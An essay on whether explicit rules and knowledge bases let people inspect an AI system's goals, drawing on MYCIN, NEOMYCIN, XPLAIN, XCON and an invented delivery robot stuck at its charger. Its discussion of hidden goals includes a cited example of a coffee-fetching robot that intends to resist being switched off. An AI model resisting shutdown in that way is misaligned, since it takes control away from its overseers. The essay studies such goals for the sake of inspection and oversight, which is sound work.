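# Does explicit symbolic knowledge representation make an AI's intentions inspectable?

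## What would it take to inspect an AI's intentions?

In symbolic artificial intelligence, programmers store what a program knows as separate statements written in symbols. This representation is explicit, meaning that a person can read and change it one statement at a time. The approach dominated AI for roughly the field's first three decades, and a good deal of business software still uses it. Artificial neural networks, the technology behind current chatbots, store what they have learned as millions or billions of numbers. The difference matters for safety because it seems that an inspector could simply read a goal stored as a statement.

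### Rules, graphs and networks

A production rule is an if-then statement, such as "If the door is open and the alarm is on, ring the bell." Running the rules takes a separate program, the inference engine. It compares the rules with the stored facts, picks one whose conditions match, carries out its action (which usually changes the facts), and starts again. *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, a survey by Davis and King first published in 1977, describes this as a select-execute loop.

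Several rules often match at once, so the engine needs a way to choose between them. It may follow a fixed order of rules or an order among the facts, prefer the most specific rule, consult a table of which rule outranks which, or favour whatever is most recent. The rules need not state which method the engine uses, and the same rules can be a different program under a different engine. Davis and King give the example of a small grammar that generates strings of symbols if the engine matches the left-hand sides of its rules, but recognises them if it matches the right-hand sides.

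A knowledge graph stores facts as labelled links between entities, such as "Paris, capital of, France". Its ontology defines the classes and relations, for instance that "capital of" runs from a city to a country. *Uncertainty Management in the Construction of Knowledge Graphs* (2024) treats "ontology" and "schema" as synonyms. *Knowledge Graphs* (2020) collects competing definitions of a knowledge graph, the simplest of which requires only entities as nodes and relations as edges, with no schema.

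A neural network stores what it learns as numbers rather than statements. Its units do simple arithmetic and pass the results along connections, and training adjusts the strength of each connection, called its weight, until the network produces the right outputs. A network that tells photographs of parcels from photographs of empty shelves might have a weight of 0.037, and nothing in the file records what that number is for. A neurosymbolic system combines a network with written rules. The network processes an image of the shelf and produces the symbol "parcel waiting", and the rules determine what happens next. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives the usual reason for combining them, which is that symbolic reasoning is sound but brittle when information is incomplete, while networks learn well from data but often lack interpretability.

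People had some practical reason to hope that explicit representation would let them inspect a machine's workings. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* reports that the medical experts who worked on MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on infections, could "examine and critique the rules without difficulty" and found the sources of poor performance fairly easily. Rules are also easy to edit. Since no rule in a pure production system calls another directly, programmers can add or delete one without rewriting the rest, and Davis and King observe that many systems keep behaving sensibly as rules are removed. A short program can also look for two rules that draw opposite conclusions from the same conditions, or for a rule that makes another redundant, and can repeat the search whenever someone adds a rule.

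Anyone can change a single weight from 0.037 to 0.05, but unlike a symbolic statement, a weight is not a claim that someone can correct. If programmers also write the system's goals as statements, it seems to follow that an inspector could read what the system intends.

### What there is to see

In the sense that matters for safety, an intention is a goal that a system has adopted and that steers its choice of actions, whether or not anyone has written it down. A hidden goal is one that steers behaviour but is missing from the goals declared in the system or its documentation, even if nobody concealed it deliberately. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), a study of language models, uses "hidden intentions" more narrowly, for covert patterns of goal-directed behaviour, but a goal that arises by accident can affect a system's actions just as much.

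*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for intention that requires neither consciousness nor a written goal. An agent intends an outcome if another action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were guaranteed the money anyway, he would no longer have a reason to start the fire, but he would still start it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intended to collect the money, and the loss of the car was a side effect, even though he knew it would burn.

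Agents built on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions offer another model, but Ward and colleagues point out that those frameworks usually take intention as given. That is little help with a trained network, which has no part labelled as an intention. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It argues that goal-directedness is not an objective measure, and that saying a system has a goal means reporting how well some formal model fits it. That caution seems right, but a model that fits well enough to predict what a machine will do is still useful to an inspector, whatever goals are.

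Someone who asks to see an AI's intentions may want to see the goal as written, the plan chosen to achieve it, or the effects the plan will have, and these may not match.

Even a written goal can be ambiguous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes the criterion used to train a system, the instruction it receives in deployment, and the objective that describes what it does. Training a system with a reward does not establish that it pursues that reward in deployment.

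The plan may include steps that an inspector who reads only the goal would not guess. Ward and colleagues describe a robot whose task is to fetch coffee. To do so, it must acquire beans, operate the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off too early. By their definition, the robot intends all of these steps, since it would skip any step that was certain to happen anyway. The plan may also change after it is inspected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention describes Michael Bratman's influential account, in which plans are typically partial and agents fill them in as circumstances develop.

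An action's effects may appear in neither the goal nor the plan. The same entry discusses a man whose job is to pump water into a house and who keeps pumping after he realises the water is poisoned. He does not intend the harm. His goal and plan are both about pumping, so an inspector would have to examine the water to find the poison.

### Five tests

"Inspectable" is too vague a word to settle any of this, and it helps to break it into five tests.

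- Readable: a person can say correctly what a single item states.
- Traceable: a person can find which items produced a given decision.
- Predictable: a person can say what the whole system will do in a case not yet seen, or after a change.
- Grounded: a symbol tracks the thing in the world that its label names.
- Complete: the declared goals are all the goals that steer behaviour.

Zachary Lipton drew a related distinction for machine-learning models in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. A model is simulatable if a person can consider the whole model at once and step through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each part has an intuitive explanation. Lipton's third notion, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure, for example whether one can prove that it settles on a unique solution. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses this scheme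 to classify models, and limits the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable.

Readability is close to Lipton's decomposability, and predictability to his simulatability. Traceability falls somewhere between the two because, as Lipton points out, a decision tree can be enormous while the path from root to leaf in any one case stays short. A person may therefore be able to follow a single decision through a model too large for anyone to hold in mind. Lipton denies that rule-based systems are intrinsically interpretable, because an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Completeness has no counterpart in his scheme, since he was writing about models that predict labels and have no goals.

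To search for hidden goals, an inspector needs completeness and grounding above all. A hidden goal is by definition missing from the declared list, so the inspector needs some assurance that the list is complete, which a closer reading of it cannot give. A goal on the list can also be mislabeled. Suppose a courier program declares the goal "parcel delivered", and that symbol turns true whenever the program registers a barcode scan. The program would meet its declared goal if it scanned every parcel and left them all in the van, even if its rules were perfectly readable and its decisions perfectly traceable. Trained components have their own version of this problem, called a reasoning shortcut, in which a network learns the wrong meanings for its symbols but still gives right answers in training.

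If people could predict what a system would do in every situation, they would hardly need to ask about its goals. In practice, they predict its behavior only in the situations they think of.

### A robot that stays at its charger

Take a delivery robot in an office building. It has one declared goal, to deliver every waiting parcel, and its inference engine runs until no parcel is left. Its programmers have written six rules:

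1. If the battery is below 20 percent and the robot is away from its charger, drive to the charger.
2. If the robot is at its charger and the battery is below 100 percent, charge to 100 percent and mark the sensors "unchecked".
3. If the robot is at its charger and the sensors are unchecked, run the sensor check and mark them "checked".
4. If the robot is carrying a parcel and is at the parcel's address, hand the parcel over.
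5. If the robot is carrying a parcel and is anywhere else, drive to the address.
6. If a parcel is waiting and the robot is carrying nothing, fetch the parcel.

When several rules match, the engine fires the one with the lowest number and then checks the facts again. A careful engineer might well put power and maintenance ahead of errands, as these rules do. The rules don't include the fact that the sensor check uses about one percent of the battery.

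On Monday morning the robot is at its charger, empty-handed, with the battery at 97 percent and a parcel waiting.

| Cycle | Battery | Sensors | Rules that match | Rule that fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | checked | 2 and 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 100% | unchecked | 3 and 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 99% | checked | 2 and 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 100% | unchecked | 3 and 6 | 3 |

Cycle 4 repeats cycle 2, and the robot will go on charging and checking until somebody intervenes. Rule 6 matches every time but never fires. Without rule 3, the robot would leave as soon as it had charged. Removing only rule 2 would also let it leave, at least until the battery ran down. If rule 6 ranked above rule 2, the robot would set off at once, but it would also set off on a nearly flat battery. Rules 2 and 3 and the tie-break together keep the robot where it is, and no rule contains an instruction to stay there.

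The six rules are about as readable as rules get. Rules in real programs can be harder to read. Davis and King describe programs in which one rule deposits an arbitrary symbol, like A00124, solely to trigger one other rule.

They are also traceable. The log traces the robot's charging at 9.40 to rule 2 and a battery reading of 99 percent. This explanation is true but not very helpful, because it covers only one action, and each action is sensible on its own. The pattern is visible only to someone who reads the whole morning's log, and by then the parcel is late.

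A reader can mispredict what the robot will do from rule 6 because of what Davis and King call implicit context. The rules have an order, so a later rule may apply only when the conditions of earlier ones are false, even though its own text does not mention them. To state its conditions in full, rule 6 would have to exclude every case in which the robot is at its charger with a battery that isn't full or with unchecked sensors. Davis and King thought this was a general difficulty, even for very simple tasks. They discuss a five-rule program that adds two single digits, and that stops adding if the fifth rule moves to the front. They also mention a family of psychological simulations in which swapping two rules produces very different behavior. In their view, reading a production system does not generally make clear "how it works so much as what it may know".

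Six rules are few enough to simulate by hand, as in the table, and a program that watches for repeated states would find this loop at once. Simpler checks for contradiction and redundancy would miss it, since rules 2 and 3 do not conflict and neither makes the other redundant. The simulation also works only for someone who knows that the sensor check uses one percent of the robot's power, because the robot would make its deliveries if the check used none.

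Whether the symbols are grounded depends on the hardware. If "parcel waiting" turns true when a scale under the mailroom shelf registers a weight, a coffee mug on the shelf would also make it true. If the battery has aged and its meter never reads above 99 percent, rule 2 would keep the robot at the charger even without rule 3. An inspector who studied only the six rules would find neither fault.

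The declared goal is also incomplete, because it does not account for what the robot does. The test proposed by Ward and colleagues gives some idea of what would. If the robot had a battery that stayed full wherever it went, rule 2 would never match, and the robot would leave after at most one sensor check. If it had its old battery but there were charging contacts under every floor tile, so that it was always at a charger, it would go on charging and checking exactly as before. By this test, the robot is aiming for a full battery, and standing in the corner is a side effect, like the loss of Alice's car. But the test fits this robot only loosely. Ward and colleagues show that their purely behavioural definition agrees with the one based on an agent's own beliefs and utility only if the agent is robustly optimal, and this robot just works down a list of rules. *Ethical Implications of Training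 Deceptive AI* (2026) applies the test to designs instead, so that an outcome is intended if causing it is the reason an algorithm has the structure it has. By that version, nobody intended the robot to sit in the corner.

An engineer who found the robot parked at its charger on Monday afternoon would call this a bug, and for a system of six rules that is probably a better word than "intention". The declaration of the robot's goals is still incomplete, because it lists only delivering parcels, while at the charger keeping the battery full takes priority over every delivery.

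## Could the expert system MYCIN say why it acted?

The delivery robot's rules ran forwards from the facts to an action, but MYCIN, the medical program from Stanford University, used a method called backward chaining. It started from a goal, such as identifying the organism behind a patient's infection, and looked up every rule that could lead to a conclusion about it. To apply a rule, it had to check the rule's conditions, and each condition became a new goal, often with rules of its own. Some of these chains ended in a question to the physician about a laboratory result or the patient's history.

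The method appeals to anyone who wants to inspect a machine's intentions, because the program always has an explicit goal that belongs to a chain of higher goals. As it ran, MYCIN recorded this chain in a history tree. Each entry held a goal, the question or rules the program had used to pursue it, and the reason any rule had failed. Physicians could read the record in English by using two commands, WHY and HOW.

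### Up and down the chain of goals

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which MYCIN tries to identify a bacterium from a blood culture. MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The physician types WHY instead of answering.

The program prints Rule 037 and its goal of determining the organism's category. Three of the rule's conditions already hold: the organism is gram-negative (from a staining test), is rod-shaped, and can grow with or without oxygen. If the patient also did not catch the infection in hospital, the rule gives "strongly suggestive evidence", with a weight of 0.8, that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*.

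When the physician types WHY again, the program shows the goal one level up, which is to identify the organism. Rule 003 uses the category to do this.

The HOW command goes down the chain of reasoning to show how MYCIN established a condition. The three established conditions are numbered 1.1 to 1.3, and the physician types HOW 1.3 to learn where the claim about oxygen came from. The program cites Rule 027, which gave a weight of 0.8 to growth with or without oxygen and 0.2 to growth only without it. For HOW 1.1, about the stain, the program answers "You said so" and gives the number of the question the physician had answered.

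MYCIN's English explanations were generated from its rules. Programmers wrote each rule in LISP, using a library of 60 basic functions, and each function had an English template with blanks for the details. The explanations therefore changed whenever the rules did. This is an advantage over what Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, calls canned text, which a programmer writes by hand and attaches to parts of a program. If someone changes the code but forgets to update the canned text, the explanation no longer matches the program.

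MYCIN could also use the same record to explain why it had not done something. When a physician asked why it had not used Rule 112, MYCIN printed a chain showing that, to find the organism's identity, it had worked through three other rules and reached a point where it needed the organism's category. Rule 112 could determine the category, but only if the identity was already known, so MYCIN had skipped it to avoid circular reasoning. Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, found that many commercial tools for building expert systems still offered minor variations on WHY and HOW.

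MYCIN treated WHY only as a request for the rule that needed a fact and the goal that rule served. Randall Davis, who developed the facility, pointed out that the program had no knowledge for answering the question in any other sense. A physician could keep typing WHY until the chain of rules ran out without learning why a rule was good medicine, or why the program had asked about hospitals before asking about something else.

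### Clancey's trouble with teaching

William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in January 1975, and by April he had written an essay about a single rule, which tells MYCIN not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a young child. Clancey (1993) recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* that he knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct. The missing reason is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth.

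Clancey met the same difficulty on a larger scale with GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students from MYCIN's rules. MYCIN had done well in several formal evaluations, so the team expected its rules to be suitable for teaching and thought they only had to put the explanation facility in a new setting. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey reports their surprise at how little the facility could do for a student. His analysis, first published as a journal article in 1983, sorts the missing knowledge into strategic, structural and support knowledge.

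His main example is Rule 543, the steroids rule. It applies if the infection is meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available, the infection is bacterial, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids. It then concludes there is evidence for *E. coli* (0.4) and, more weakly, for two other bacteria.

MYCIN did not store support knowledge, which is the reason a rule is true. For example, it did not store the fact that steroids weaken the immune response, which can let bacteria that normally live in the body cause an infection.

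Structural knowledge is the scheme of classes and relations behind the terms in a rule. Taking steroids is one of several ways to become a "compromised host", a patient with weakened defences. The three organisms are all gram-negative rods, which are unusual causes of bacterial meningitis. A physician knows this scheme, but MYCIN's rules did not include even the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

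Strategic knowledge is the plan for what to investigate and when. A physician asks about steroids at this stage to see whether to consider more possible causes, whereas MYCIN generated the same question because it had reached the fourth condition of Rule 543.

MYCIN's strategy lay in the order of its rules' conditions. Order doesn't change the logical meaning of conditions joined by "and", but MYCIN checked them from first to last. The opening conditions of Rule 543 therefore made it settle whether the patient had meningitis, and whether bacteria were the cause, before it considered steroids. Rule 535, about alcoholism, opens with the same three conditions and adds two more, that the patient is over 17 and that the patient is an alcoholic. The age condition keeps the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. Only the alcoholism is medical evidence for the bacteria in the conclusion.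 Clancey found that the vast majority of rules had just one condition of this kind, but the notation doesn't distinguish it from the others.

He then drew the network of goals and listed the order in which the program settled them. It first decided whether there was an infection, what kind it was, whether any cultures were contaminated, whether the good ones showed significant growth, and which organism was present. It then turned to circumstantial evidence and decided whether the patient had meningitis, whether the meningitis was bacterial, and which bacteria the treatment should cover. This sensible plan runs from the general to the specific, but no single rule contains it, and WHY could never have printed it.

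When several rules bore on the same goal, MYCIN tried them in numerical order, and the numbers reflected only the order in which people had entered the rules. If it asked about alcoholism before steroids, that was because Rule 535 came before Rule 543. An inspector who inferred a purpose from that sequence would be wrong. The order of the conditions within a rule was deliberate, but nothing in the rule base distinguished it from the accidental order of the rules.

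The experts often could not supply the reasons for the rules either, so the programmers' record-keeping was not the only problem. When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken. A fluent answer could also be false. For example, medical students had long learned to think of bacteria "eating glucose", which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists have discredited this explanation, though it still works as a memory aid.

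### Writing the reasons down

To fix this, Clancey rebuilt MYCIN's rule base as NEOMYCIN, which separated these kinds of knowledge. NEOMYCIN stored facts about diseases in one place, with labels for relations such as cause and subtype. It stored strategy in metarules, which are rules about how to use other rules, and organized them under named tasks such as grouping and refining the current hypotheses. MYCIN already had a few metarules, but they were as specific as its other rules. One put certain bacteria ahead of others in cases of pelvic abscess without stating the underlying principle, which is to consider common causes first.

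NEOMYCIN's metarules expressed such principles in general terms, such as "If there are unusual causes, then pursue them." When the current hypothesis is bacterial meningitis, the program looks up the organisms labelled as unusual causes in its knowledge store, finds gram-negative rods among them, and pursues those. It can therefore answer a WHY question by describing its strategy. In an example from Southwick, a user asks why it matters whether a patient has been in hospital recently, and the program answers that it is filling in the picture by looking into her medical history.

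Untangling the original rules took many hours of consultation with the people who had written them, and some of the strategy stayed implicit. The order of NEOMYCIN's metarules, for example, led the program to examine alternatives at the same level of the disease hierarchy before going deeper, and Clancey listed this as a strategy that was still implicit. Whenever programmers write down a strategy, some other mechanism has to apply it, so an inspector has to examine that mechanism too.

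NEOMYCIN also stored no support knowledge. Clancey had only a separate demonstration program for that. It restated the conditions of 40 rules about bacterial meningitis as steps in a standard story of infection, in which an organism enters the body, reaches a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. Its explanation of the alcoholism rule was that alcoholics have weak defences and may inhale secretions, which carry organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs.

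William Swartout started from a different program, MIT's Digitalis Therapy Advisor. Digitalis strengthens the heartbeat, but a helpful dose is close to a poisonous one. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) describes informal trials in the spring of 1979 in which medical students and fellows ran the advisor and asked Swartout questions aloud. One asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. The patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis, but only Swartout could explain that, because the program contained the reduction without the reason for it. He compares the program to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

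His solution, XPLAIN, used a program to write the advisor and record its reasoning as it did so. He gave this automatic programmer a store of medical facts, such as that low potassium in the blood can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm and that too much digitalis can do the same. He also gave it general principles of treatment. One was that the advisor should reduce the dose when a patient has a finding that can cause the same dangerous effect as the drug. The automatic programmer matched this principle against the facts, found that low potassium and high calcium both fitted, and wrote code for each.

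The two versions answer differently when the advisor asks for the patient's calcium level and the user types "why?". The old version printed its chain of goals: to begin therapy, to check sensitivities as one step of that, and to check the sensitivity due to calcium. The XPLAIN version prints the causal argument and adds that it treats calcium the same way as potassium, which it has just explained.

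Swartout did not formally analyze the 1979 trials, and his case for XPLAIN rests largely on comparing its explanations with the old ones. The new explanations are plainly better, but the comparison doesn't show whether physicians made better decisions with them. XPLAIN had also rewritten only parts of the advisor.

A mistake found along the way is more persuasive. The old advisor treated myxedema, a thyroid disease, as something that made patients more sensitive to digitalis, and it applied a reduction factor of 0.67. Its explanations showed this step openly. Swartout tried to derive the step from a general principle but couldn't, and he found in the medical literature that the disease slows the removal of the drug through the kidneys rather than making patients more sensitive to it. A faithful trace of the old code could not have revealed the error, because the code did exactly what the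 trace described. But the benefit went to the builder, who found the error while working out the reasons, before any user had read them.

In *Explanations in knowledge systems*, Swartout, Paris and Moore describe a later framework, Explainable Expert Systems, that goes further by capturing justifications, general problem-solving strategies and the system's terminology. They tested its explanations mainly on one prototype. Capturing terminology addresses a problem from the 1979 trials, when one user could not tell whether "stable" kidney function had to be normal or could be abnormal but unchanging.

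Swartout also proposed that XPLAIN could simplify as teachers do, by keeping old versions of its code and presenting them as "white lies" before explaining how things really worked. It might describe a fixed cut in the dose, for instance, when the current program used a sliding scale. That could well help a student, but an inspector would lose the guarantee that made MYCIN's explanations worth having, which is that they described the rules then in force. Southwick proposes a standard better suited to safety, that an explanation should equip the user to refute the conclusion. He warns that some explanations leave people happy with a conclusion without equipping them to refute it.

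### Clancey's second thoughts

By 1993 Clancey had changed his mind about what a stored reason is. As a young researcher he had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". He now wrote that a more accurate label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know." He had also thought of support knowledge as objective documentation of why a rule is correct, but now called it "a design rationale", which should cite how the earlier model fell short in use. He pointed out that people can find any number of rationalizations for or against a representation as circumstances change.

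The distinction matters for inspection because only some of this written knowledge controlled the program as it ran. Without one of its metarules, NEOMYCIN would ask different questions. But adding or deleting a note about blackened teeth on the tetracycline rule would not change when MYCIN withheld the drug. XPLAIN falls in between because it used its principles to generate the advisor's code, but the finished advisor could run without them. A stored justification is good evidence of what the builders had in mind, but much weaker evidence of what the program is doing.

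Clancey still defended the division into strategy, structure and support, but he had come to see a drawback in explicitness. If programmers replace a loose maxim with the exact conditions for using it, the program needs more data and may fail to apply the maxim in cases where it would have helped. He also now described a "glass box" as a relation between a design and the practices of a community, and no longer as a property of the program alone. He wrote that if he had held this view in 1975, he would have given MYCIN to medical students and challenged them to defeat it with new cases from the clinic and explain why it failed. This would have tested their understanding of the program more rigorously than reading its explanations.

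### MYCIN and the five tests

The physicians who worked on MYCIN's rules could read them. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981) reports that people who had not written the rules found them difficult to modify, and later rule bases grew much larger. MYCIN's great strength was that a physician could trace any question up to the goal it served and any conclusion down to a rule or a typed answer.

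Predicting what MYCIN would do was harder, because a reader had to know how the inference engine ordered its work. Knowing the medical reason for a rule could even mislead. A physician who knows that children aren't given tetracycline because it can blacken their teeth might still give it to a child who would otherwise die of the infection. A reader who understood the rule that way might expect MYCIN to make the same exception, but it had no means of doing so.

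MYCIN could not examine patients, so it relied on the physician to connect its terms to the facts, and the chain of HOW questions ended at "You said so." The meanings of terms in its rules also drifted. "Significance" grew to cover both evidence of infection and the absence of contamination in a culture. Vague terms did not stop the program from giving correct advice, so nobody had to clarify them to improve its performance.

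MYCIN's declared goals were incomplete. Rule 092 stated the top goal, to find the best therapy, though not the plan for reaching it. But the rules also attached numbers to their conclusions, such as the 0.4 for *E. coli* in the steroids rule. A reader would take that number as the strength of the evidence, especially since the English version of the rule begins "There is evidence that". Clancey found that the numbers in causal rules like this one generally mixed probability with a judgement of costs and benefits, including how important it was to consider a diagnosis when choosing a treatment. Some of the 0.4 may therefore reflect how bad it would be to leave *E. coli* untreated. This judgement about what matters could affect what MYCIN prescribed, but neither WHY nor HOW could separate it from the medical evidence.

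## Did rule bases stay understandable as they grew?

A physician using MYCIN could follow one chain of rules at a time. Maintainers of a large rule base had a harder job, because before changing a rule they had to work out what else the change would affect. The best-known case is R1 (later renamed XCON), a program that configured computers for the American manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC).

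DEC let customers choose from a long list of processors, disk drives, cabinets and cables, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. R1 took a customer's order, added any missing parts, and drew diagrams showing where each of the 90 or so components went. DEC had already tried and failed several times to write a conventional program for this.

### From 250 rules to 10,129

*The Formative Years* (McDermott, 1981) covers the early history of the program, which McDermott developed at Carnegie Mellon University. The prototype of April 1979 had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders. From its mistakes on harder orders, McDermott guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed. By September it had 750 rules, so handling special situations had taken twice as many rules as the basic task.

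That autumn six experts checked R1's configurations for 50 real orders. They found 12 mistakes, ten of them in details that DEC's human configurers did not work out at all. DEC put the program into regular use in January 1980, and over the last eight months of the year factory staff filed problem reports on about 40 percent of orders. About a fifth of the reports came from a misunderstanding by the person who filed them. The rest divided fairly evenly among wrong rules, missing rules, errors in the parts database and errors in the input.

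Meanwhile McDermott and three colleagues rewrote R1 and cut it to about 500 rules. They removed about 300 rules, half of them by merging duplicates, replacing groups of specific rules with general ones, and simplifying R1's methods. McDermott concluded that adding knowledge piece by piece tends to leave a rule base "convoluted" and harder for a maintainer to understand than it needs to be. He expected R1 to need rewriting again.

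Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, put XCON at 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. The program still performed satisfactorily, but DEC was finding it increasingly hard to change. *Configuring the Computer System*, course notes from the University of Auckland, gives a total of 10,129 rules for September 1988. The two counts may not cover the same set of programs, since an increase of more than 60 percent in little over a year is surprising.

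The last column of the table gives the number of pairs of rules, which is *n*(*n* − 1)/2 for *n* rules. The delivery robot's six rules make 15 pairs.

| Date | Rules | Pairs of rules |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | 31,125 |
| September 1979 | 750 | 280,875 |
| April 1980, before the rewrite | 772 | 297,606 |
| June 1980, after the rewrite | 500 | 124,750 |
| December 1980 | 850 | 360,825 |
| 1987 | 6,200 | 19,216,900 |
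| September 1988 | 10,129 | 51,293,256 |

### A rule about a disk drive

The Auckland notes print one of XCON's rules in approximate English, as an example of the "mind-numbing triviality" of the decisions involved. It places a disk drive in a cabinet. A bus, in this rule, is a shared connection between parts of the computer, and a controller is the circuitry that operates a drive. Slightly simplified, the rule fires if:

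1. the current step is mounting options in containers;
2. the computer is not one of five listed VAX models;
3. no drive on the IDC bus still needs configuring;
4. an RL02 drive needs a place in a cabinet, its controller sits on a Unibus, and it is the first drive assigned;
5. no other RL02 drive awaiting a place has a controller nearer the processor;
6. the drive needs a cable to a controller;
7. the drive has no connections yet;
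8. the controller reserved for it is on a Unibus;
9. that controller needs a cable of a type and quantity that would suit the drive;
10. the controller has no drive yet;
11. the Unibus cabinets have no disk spaces left;
12. there is a description of a disk cabinet other than the H9643;
13. a disk cabinet is still unconfigured;
14. the top space in that cabinet is free.

The rule then marks the drive as configured and the space as full, records the cable connection and the drive's position, and creates labels for the diagrams.

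Anyone who learns the hardware terms can read this rule. But according to the comments that accompany it, six of its fourteen conditions control when it runs and have little to do with whether the drive fits, much like the opening conditions of MYCIN's steroids rule. Condition 1 confines the rule to one step of the process. Conditions 3, 5 and 11 keep it from running until other rules have dealt with certain drives and spaces, and conditions 7 and 10 check that its own work has not already been done. A reader can't tell when condition 3 will hold without knowing which other rules configure drives on the IDC bus, and this rule does not name them. Other rules also determine the length of the cable.

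### How an edit reaches distant rules

XCON's rules affected one another through working memory, a shared store of facts about the order and the configuration so far. *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) describes the same arrangement in a program that turned astronomers' requests into the detailed parameters needed to schedule the telescope. The program was written in OPS5, the rule language that McDermott's team used for the rewrite of R1. Eight months after it went into operation, its main designer handed it over to a colleague who had had little to do with it.

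The new maintainer could easily find the rules for a task such as merging two exposures, because they were all in one file. It was much harder to work out what a new merging rule would change elsewhere. One existing rule creates a record that two parallel exposures may be merged. Another deletes the record if the first exposure only helps the telescope find its target. If someone adds a second deletion rule, the record may no longer be there for the other rules that match it, even though nobody has edited those rules. In Lindenmayer and colleagues' six-rule example, adding one deletion rule can directly affect four of the others.

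Tie-breaking adds another kind of dependence. When two rules match and one uses all the facts that the other does plus more, OPS fires the one that uses more, on the assumption that someone wrote it for a special case. McDermott (1980) reports in *R1* that the program relied heavily on this. Each subtask had a closing rule whose only conditions were that the subtask was active and was the most recent one. Every other rule in the subtask had those conditions and more, so the closing rule always fired last, though it had no condition about the rest of the work. Adding a rule to the subtask could therefore change when the subtask closed, and deleting a condition that looked redundant could make a special-case rule lose its priority.

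But most pairs of rules do not interact. One rule can affect another through working memory only if it changes a kind of record that the other reads, and OPS5 rules specify the kinds of record they use. In R1, also, only rules for the same subtask competed with each other to fire. In April 1980, three of its six main subtasks had 196, 87 and 256 rules. Even if the other 233 rules all belonged to a single subtask, fewer than 28 percent of the 297,606 possible pairs would have been for the same subtask.

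Lindenmayer and colleagues propose to measure coupling by dividing the number of actual links between rules by *n*², the number there would be if every rule could feed every rule, including itself. They had not yet written the program to calculate it. Even when this ratio is low, a large rule base can have more links than a maintainer can remember. If one in a thousand pairs of XCON's rules had interacted in 1987, there would have been about 19,000 interactions. A count of pairs also leaves out larger combinations, such as the two rules and the tie-break that kept the delivery robot at its charger.

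McDermott's own experience was more encouraging. In 1980 his team added about 50 rules so that, when an order was incomplete, R1 could configure it again without the parts that could not yet work. About 100 more rules let it follow the special requirements of large customers. Nobody had planned for either addition, but both required almost no change to existing rules. New maintainers at DEC needed about three months to become proficient in OPS5, and could then make suitable changes whenever a fault came up.

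This is good evidence that rules were easy to add at that size, but weaker evidence that people could foresee the results, because the customer rules changed working memory and the old rules then ran on the changed facts. *A trade-off between domain knowledge and problem-solving method* looks back on systems of this kind and agrees that their rules were very easy to add, but reports that additions "invariably affected the prior performance of the system". Ajit (2008), in *Constraint Capture and Maintenance in engineering design*, quotes a similar verdict from Coenen, who in 1992 cited XCON as proof that the simplicity of adding and replacing elements was "illusory".

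### RIME and PROSE

By 1987 DEC was rewriting XCON in a new rule language, RIME. According to Yen, Juang and MacGregor's *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* (1991), one of the main difficulties in maintaining XCON was that programmers had not properly specified what each rule did. RIME required programmers to organise rules by their part in a decision, such as proposing possible steps, eliminating some, choosing one or carrying it out. DEC also divided the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialise in part of the product range.

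Bachant (1988) also presents RIME as a programming method, and as groundwork for a future tool to help collect the knowledge for a system like XCON. XCON ran well every day, so DEC understood XCON's task at one level, but Bachant thought this understanding was still too incomplete for designing the tool. Soloway and colleagues assessed the new version of XCON while DEC was still writing it, so they could judge its potential to make maintenance easier but had no long maintenance record to examine.

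Yen and colleagues built CLASP, a system in which a rule's job is written down explicitly. Each rule's action names an operation, such as displaying a car's status, and separate methods specify the details, one for low tyre pressure and another for low brake fluid. The operation also lists the criteria for choosing among its methods. For example, it might first drop any that the programmer has ranked lower, then keep the most specific, then take the newest. Because these criteria are listed in the operation instead of being built into the inference engine, a maintainer can change them for one operation without affecting the others. Yen and colleagues argue for these benefits from a simple example, so they leave open how well the approach would work with thousands of rules.

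AT&T moved further away from production rules. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) describes PROSE, a program for configuring telephone equipment, and cites the expense of maintaining R1's rules. PROSE stored most of its product knowledge as descriptions of the equipment. For example, one type of shelf has seven slots that two kinds of circuit pack share, so it can hold at most seven of these packs in total.

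That constraint holds whatever the program did first, so readers don't need to know which step PROSE has reached to understand it, as they would with XCON's disk-drive rule. PROSE can also use the same description to generate a configuration or to check one a customer has put together by hand. The description language detects many contradictions when it compiles the knowledge base, and product experts could understand the entries with a little help. To make inference efficient, the developers accepted a language that cannot express "not" and has only a limited way to express "or".

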